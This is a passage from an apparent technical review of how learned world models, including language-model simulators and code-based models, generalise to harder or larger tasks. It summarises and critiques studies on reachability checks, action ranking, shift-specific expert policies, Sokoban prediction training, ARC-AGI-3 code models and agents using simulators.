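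With the evaluator, Skipper estimated distances more accurately, pursued fewer unreachable targets and did better on the test boards, based on 20 training runs per version. The main measure averages performance over the four test densities, whose mean equals the training density, so a higher average does not by itself show improvement on the harder boards. Zhao also plots each density separately and reports that the versions with the new training examples did better on both training and test boards, so part of the benefit is better performance in general.

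The evaluator also improved LEAP, which plans a single chain of subgoals. One impossible subgoal makes the whole chain fail, whereas Skipper can choose another path. Larger boards needed more subgoals, so LEAP's chains were more likely to include an impossible one. LEAP failed so often on the 12×12 boards that Zhao presented its results on 8×8 boards. The evaluator helped LEAP much more on plain lava boards, which have no items and therefore no temporarily infeasible targets.

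For Dyna, the evaluator discards an imagined transition if the agent is unlikely to reach the predicted next state in one step. This prevents the agent from updating its values using impossible states. Dyna's value estimates became more accurate and its performance improved significantly. However, Zhao measured this only on the 50 training boards, so the result does not show that the evaluator helps Dyna on new or harder boards.

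Rejecting unreachable targets excludes both nonexistent states produced by the generator and real states that the agent can no longer reach. It cannot correct the value of a reachable state, and a check that tests only reachability could accept a wrong prediction. For instance, if the model predicts that a step east will take the agent south, the check could accept this because the southern cell may well be one step away. Checking each target also requires a further network prediction. After rejecting a target, a background planner can skip the update, but other planners must generate another target or explore at random.

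The tests on denser lava make this one of the few remedies in this section with evidence under a difficulty shift, but the training and test boards were always the same size. Zhao also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2 but lacked the computing power to obtain results.

### Ranking actions by their imagined results

A policy that usually fails on an unfamiliar task may still occasionally propose a good action. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to find such actions before each steered decision, without retraining anything. Its robot arm runs π0, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

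1. The policy proposes five sequences of ten actions, and the system adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper.
2. The world model predicts what the camera would show after each sequence.
3. A separate value model, trained to judge progress from images, scores how far each imagined result advances the instruction.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

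The researchers tested this in a new laboratory with four objects unlike those in the policy's training data. Each method made 20 attempts to pick up each object and place it in a container.

| Method | Successful attempts out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 19 | 23.75% |
| Ranking the policy's proposals | 34 | 42.50% |
| Ranking the proposals and simple movements | 53 | 66.25% |
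| Choosing at random from the same options | 0 | 0% |
| Ranking only the simple movements | 0 | 0% |

Ranking the policy's own proposals almost doubled its success rate, so the policy often proposed better actions than the one it would have taken. Adding simple movements raised the success rate by a further 24 points by providing options the policy had not proposed. Random choice is a weak baseline here because eight of the 13 options were simple movements that could not solve the task alone.

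DreamSteer also helped the robot choose the object named in its instructions, raising accuracy from 38.75% to 56.25%. An attempt counted as correct if the robot tried to grasp the object or made consistent contact with it, even if the robot failed to pick it up. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, so this improvement is less certain.

Cui and colleagues argue that the method works because its components generalise differently. The policy learned mainly from successful demonstrations on a limited range of robots. The world model could also learn from failures, random play, other robots and human hands, and the value model from an even wider range of images. The models that evaluate the policy's proposals can therefore handle objects that are unfamiliar to the policy.

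The results are consistent with this argument, but the researchers did not measure how well each component generalised to the test objects. On a dataset that the models had not seen, the value model's scores for real and imagined videos had a correlation of 0.66, so the imagined videos preserved much of the ranking, but not all of it. For the lava boards, the value estimate and the world model learned from the same training set, so neither could make up for gaps in the other's data.

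DreamSteer addresses cases where a policy has useful options but chooses poorly among them, by replacing the agent's own value estimate with a more broadly trained one. It fails when none of the options is good, or when different outcomes look alike to the single camera. Each steered decision takes about 13 seconds, or roughly one second per option, although evaluating the options in parallel would reduce this.

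The test objects differed in appearance, shape and material, but the task remained a short pick-and-place, so the experiment does not show that DreamSteer can handle longer or more crowded tasks. DreamSteer looks ten actions ahead and rewards visible progress, which could lead a robot into a dead end if the only route to its goal first takes it further away.

### Adding an expert for a recognised shift

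Haiyang Zhao's method leaves the original controller unchanged and trains a small extra policy, called an expert, for each kind of shift. A frozen image encoder compares the current situation with examples of the original environment and of known shifts. If it recognises a shift, the matching expert adds a correction to the controller's action; otherwise, the controller acts alone.

The experts learn from data collected in the shifted environment, so the method is not zero-shot. Training uses pairs of actions, one associated with a higher return than the other. If $\tilde{a}$ is the corrected action, $a^+$ the better action and $a^-$ the worse one, the loss is

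$$\max\left(0,\; m + d(\tilde{a},a^+) - d(\tilde{a},a^-)\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two actions and $m$ a margin. Suppose the controller's action is 0.2, the better action 0.6, the worse one −0.1 and the margin 0.5. The loss is 0.6 without a correction. Adding 0.3 brings the action to 0.5 and the loss to zero.

Haiyang Zhao tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and a running robot called Cheetah. The shifts made the torso three or five times as heavy, multiplied gravity by five, or reduced the motors' gear ratio to 0.3. These changes alter the physics, so they are not difficulty shifts.

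The table gives the average change in return over 30 test episodes. The second test uses different random seeds but the same experts, with no further training.

| Robot and shift | Change in first test | Change in second test |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, torso mass ×3 | +5.25 (p = 0.0006) | +6.91 (p < 0.0001) |
| Walker, torso mass ×5 | +5.95 (p = 0.0002) | +8.08 (p < 0.0001) |
| Walker, gravity ×5 | +2.61 (p = 0.06) | – |
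| Walker, gear ratio 0.3 | −17.05 (p = 0.07) | – |
| Cheetah, torso mass ×3 | +2.35 (p = 0.09) | +1.05 (p = 0.26) |
| Cheetah, torso mass ×5 | +10.81 (p < 0.001) | +5.34 (p = 0.002) |

The walker's gains with a heavier torso are statistically significant but small. Without an expert, the controller scored about 26 with either extra mass, compared with more than 930 under separate changes to friction and damping. Gaining five to eight points therefore leaves the walker far from normal performance. All the walker results come from one trained controller, so the p-values do not measure how much the benefit would vary between training runs.

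Neither the gravity result nor the result for Cheetah with three times the torso mass is significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest, because the study describes the Cheetah values as two-sided but its confidence intervals imply that they are one-sided. Two-sided values would be about twice as large. The gravity value may have the same problem. An earlier version of the method, which trained on pairs with smaller differences in return, produced no reliable gains for the walker even with a heavier torso.

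The expert appeared to hurt performance with the lower gear ratio. Haiyang Zhao suggests that experts work only when the shift makes the controller fail consistently. The controller nearly always did badly with a heavier torso, but its returns with the lower gear ratio ranged from about 15 to 90, so differences between good and bad episodes may have reflected chance more than better actions.

An expert may not help even with a milder version of the same shift. When the torso was only twice as heavy, the system still applied an expert 70% of the time, and the average return fell from 40.1 to 35.9. For shifts of this kind, the method can correct actions that the original model and planner get wrong, but it needs data and a new expert for each shift. Keeping the experts separate protects the original behaviour. Retraining the whole controller lowered return in the original environment by 20.1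 points in one test and 49.7 in another, while the experts caused no significant change.

Detecting a shift was much easier than correcting for it. A simple detector separated the original environment from the shifted ones almost perfectly, even for unseen torso masses. But eight methods for distinguishing known shifts from new ones did little better than chance. A reliable detector could still trigger the lava planner's switch to random search, but Haiyang Zhao tested this one only on changes to the physics.

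## Do world models expressed in language or code carry over to larger tasks?

A world model expressed as rules might need no adjustment on a larger level. The rule "a box moves when the agent pushes it into an empty cell" does not depend on the size of the map or the number of boxes, so a program that applies it works on any board the program can read. A language model can also process boards of different sizes as text, and it has some information about boxes, walls and doors from its earlier training.

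Such a model can still fail on a larger level, because it may have learned something narrower than the rule, such as a list of moves it has seen. Even with the correct rule, the planner still has to search for a solution. A 6×6 Sokoban board with a wall around the edge has at most 16 open cells, so one player and one box can be arranged in at most 240 ways. A 10×10 board has up to 64 open cells, so one player and two boxes can be arranged in up to 124,992 ways. The planner then has about 520 times as many positions to consider under the same rule.

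### Teaching a language model to predict before it plays

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPA, which teaches a small language model to predict states before training it to play better with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model plays the game, and before each action it writes down the current board, including the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, and predicts the next board. The researchers then replace both boards with the true ones from the simulator and fine-tune the model on the corrected text.

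With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SPA raised the success rate on 6×6 Sokoban levels with one box from 25.6% to 59.8%. Adding the coordinates alone raised it to 52.7%, so learning to predict contributed about seven points. Prediction helped much more in FrozenLake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The coordinates alone raised the success rate from 22.1% to 27.6%, and SPA raised it to 70.9%.

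The researchers then tested an agent trained on the small Sokoban levels on 10×10 levels with two boxes, and on FrozenLake.

| Test | Agent | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10×10, two boxes | SPA, trained on 6×6 with one box | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Sokoban, 10×10, two boxes | Baseline | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| FrozenLake | SPA, trained on Sokoban | 15.9% | 49.2% |
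| FrozenLake | Baseline | 17.2% | 49.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe the Sokoban baseline as trained directly on the harder levels and conclude that SPA generalises to them. However, the advantage is tiny and comes from single training runs. The SPA agent solves fewer than one in 100 of the larger levels, so it has hardly learned to play them. The Sokoban baseline may also not have been trained, because the FrozenLake baseline has exactly the same scores as Qwen2.5-1.5B before any training. If so, the comparison shows only that training on small levels was slightly better than no training.

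The agent's predictions were often wrong even on small boards. They matched the true next board 31.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 46.6% later in reinforcement learning, although one prediction may cover several moves. Because the agent had not reliably learned the rule, its poor result on larger boards does not show that a correct rule fails to carry over. SPA also does not search with its predictions. Chen and colleagues describe the learned model as a starting point for reinforcement learning, not a simulator.

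In another test, they taught the model to predict 4×4 FrozenLake boards, then trained it further on 6×6 boards with reinforcement learning. It learned faster and finished with a higher score than agents without prediction training, but did less well than SPA trained on 6×6 boards throughout. All these agents used small and now dated models, either Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters or Llama 3.2 with 1 billion.

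### Do long text rollouts work in the real environment?

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators that other agents could act in. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict an environment's next text response from the history and the latest action. The training data consisted of recorded attempts from GPT-4o, 40,000 in each of three environments and 70,000 in the fourth, an online shop.

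In the test of long rollouts, an agent completes a task inside the world model, and its actions are then replayed in the real environment. The replays' success rate is divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means actions chosen inside the world model succeed about as often as actions chosen in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents for the Qwen2.5-7B world model.

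| Environment | Exact one-step predictions | Success acting in the real environment | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld's one-step score is misleadingly low because the same state can be described in different words. WebShop's low ratio reflects a real weakness, since the world model must predict search results from a large and varied catalogue. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

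The ratio can hide errors because it compares overall success rates, not results on individual tasks. It also doesn't measure false successes inside the model. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the Qwen2.5-7B world model, but only 69% of those attempts worked when replayed.

The world models were less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues explain that weaker agents take actions that do little to advance the task, which leads them into situations that are rare in the training data. This is the same coverage problem, caused by a change of agent instead of a harder level.

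Training on attempts from a mixture of agents helped in some cases. The researchers compared a SciWorld model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o attempts with one trained on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents. With the mixed data, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of them, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average ratio for four agents outside the training data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini. The ratio stayed the same for GPT-4.1 and fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

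In ALFWorld, success inside the world models stayed close to success in the actual environment when the layout changed and when the rooms were of new types. This is good evidence that the world models had not merely memorised layouts. However, the researchers gave the world models a full description of each starting state and did not deliberately make the test homes larger or the tasks longer. Newer models have since replaced all seven agents, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

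### A program that must reproduce every recorded move

Code can apply a rule exactly, and a computer can check the code against past experience. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses code as its world model in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells where the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. A coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol writes a Python program with two functions, one that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action, and one that tests whether a grid completes the level.

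1. The program starts by predicting that nothing ever changes.
2. After each real move, the system records the old grid, the action and the new grid.
3. Before the next move, it runs the program on every recorded transition. If a single cell is wrong, the agent must correct the program before it can move again.
4. Once the program reproduces the whole record, a breadth-first search looks for a route to the goal, up to eight moves ahead.
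5. The system carries out the route one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction, which joins the record.

If the agent does not yet know the goal, it searches for reachable grids with a conspicuous change, such as a colour disappearing. It then tests whether reaching one of them completes the level.

Twin completed 179 of the 183 levels in the 25 public games and scored 93.3 out of 100 for completion and efficiency. The same language model in an ordinary coding tool completed 148 levels and scored 61.1. Later levels of a game have new layouts and sometimes new rules, but Twin keeps revising its program as it plays. Its high score therefore shows that it learns quickly, but not that a finished program would work unchanged on later levels.

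Skoutnev and colleagues tested how far the final programs generalised by comparing the programs' predictions with the real games. A prediction counted as correct only if all 4,096 cells matched.

| Test | Predictions | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 11,314 | 99.4% |
| Actions never tried in a state the agent had visited | 20,790 | 70.1% |
| Transitions across levels or games | 98 | 16.3% |

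The 70.1% accuracy for untried actions is an average of very different results across games. In tu93, the program correctly predicted the outcomes of 98.8% of untried actions. In wa30, it reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but correctly predicted the outcomes of only 9.9% of untried actions. Even a world model written in code can therefore fit past transitions and still predict new ones poorly, because it can contain special cases that match the record without capturing the underlying rule.

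Some of the errors were harmless. In cd82, the program mispredicted 43% of untried transitions, but 90% of its error was in 11 cells of a progress bar. The errors in wa30 were spread across the playing area. Twin still completed all nine levels of wa30 with full marks, because it stops after one wrong prediction and repairs the program. On the lava board, however, one wrong prediction can kill the agent before Twin can make the repair.

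The test across levels or games is the closest to the question of larger tasks, but it is small and mixes changes of level with changes of game. There is no reason to expect a program written for one game to predict another correctly, so we cannot tell from the 16.3% how often a program would fail on a later level of its own game.

The programs show how code can be tied to one level. In ft09, the agent's first test for the goal described one finished board, and it wrongly accepted the unsolved board at the start of the next level. The agent then rewrote the test as a condition that any finished board must meet. In bp35, where most of the map is off-screen, the program stored 56 strips of map that the agent had seen, and it predicted empty sky everywhere else. The stored strips cannot help on a new map, but the program's rules for movement might.

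Skoutnev and colleagues also ran the same search in the final programs and in the real games. Starting six moves before the end of 174 completed levels, the search found a way to finish 159 levels in the real games and 107 in the programs. Only 82 of the 107 plans from the programs worked in the real games. Starting from the beginning of each level, with a limit of 200,000 states, the search found a way to finish 61 levels in the real games and 47 in the programs, and 32 of those 47 plans worked.

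Twin had taken a median of 17 moves on levels that at least one search solved from the beginning, compared with 46 on levels that neither solved. The search therefore often failed on long levels, even when it used the true rules. A program that carries over perfectly to a larger level would still need a better search method.

### Programs that represent uncertainty

Twin's programs predict a single outcome and assume that the screen shows everything that matters. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its method, Pinductor, has a language model write a program for the starting state, the effects of actions, the agent's observations and the rewards. The language model works from a description of the task, a list of the types of object and action, and usually ten demonstrations, none of which reveal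 the hidden state.

To score a program, Pinductor keeps several guesses about the hidden state, called particles. The program moves each particle forward and predicts what the agent would observe. Each particle then receives a weight

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(\hat{o}_i,o)}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $d(\hat{o}_i,o)$ is the distance between the predicted and actual observations, and κ sets how severely to penalise a mismatch. With κ = 0.2, two particles at distances of 0.1 and 0.5 receive 88% and 12% of the weight. A program scores well if its weighted particles keep predicting what the agent really observed. The language model sees the score and the worst errors, and revises the program.

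Six and colleagues used Qwen 3.6 Plus for their main experiments and tested Pinductor on five small gridworlds, a block-stacking task and three difficulties of MineSweeper. After three practice episodes, Pinductor did about as well overall as DreamerV3 after 1,000 episodes. It did better in the lava gridworld and on easy MineSweeper, and worse on two other gridworlds. DreamerV3 had the same demonstrations but started without a language model's knowledge, so the comparison reflects the value of prior knowledge as much as the value of code.

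On medium and hard MineSweeper, every method that had to infer where the mines were performed very poorly, even when the researchers supplied the true program. Winning takes 30 safe clicks in a row at medium difficulty and 54 at hard, so an agent with a 5% risk of hitting a mine on each click would lose most games. The researchers attribute the poor results to the limits of inferring the hidden state and planning so far ahead, rather than to the quality of the programs.

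Six and colleagues did not test whether a program Pinductor learned on an easy board works on a harder one, and they leave transfer between tasks to future work. Block stacking shows one way such a program could fail. Pinductor's reward there was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the true program with the same planner. The researchers traced the learned program's error to a single rule, because the demonstrations did not show what the gripper does at the end of the row. The result also depends on luck, since only 18 of 50 identical requests to the language model produced an exactly correct program for this task.

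### Having a simulator and using it well

Twin and Pinductor use fixed search procedures to explore their programs. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let the language model decide at each step whether to act in the real environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. Because the copy was exact, any failure to benefit had to come from how the agent used it.

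The table gives average success rates over FrozenLake, Sokoban, a navigation task and a robot-arm task. The last column shows how often the agent tried the simulator at least once.

| Agent | Without simulator | With simulator | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
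| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine agents did worse with a perfect simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did slightly better. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but got slightly worse at navigation. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every attempt, and its performance fell the most. Forcing agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance on all four tasks.

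Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated actions in loops, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread the simulated results. GPT-4o helped classify these failures, so their relative frequency is uncertain. Agents that called the simulator more often had less success, but this may be partly because they called it more on difficult levels. All nine models now have successors, which may use a simulator better.

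A world model can help when the agent has a clear rule for using it. In WebShop, Li and colleagues had agents check each purchase in the world model and complete it only if the model predicted success. All seven agents did better, even though WebShop was the environment their world models simulated worst. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50, perhaps because the repeated checks changed how the agent behaved.
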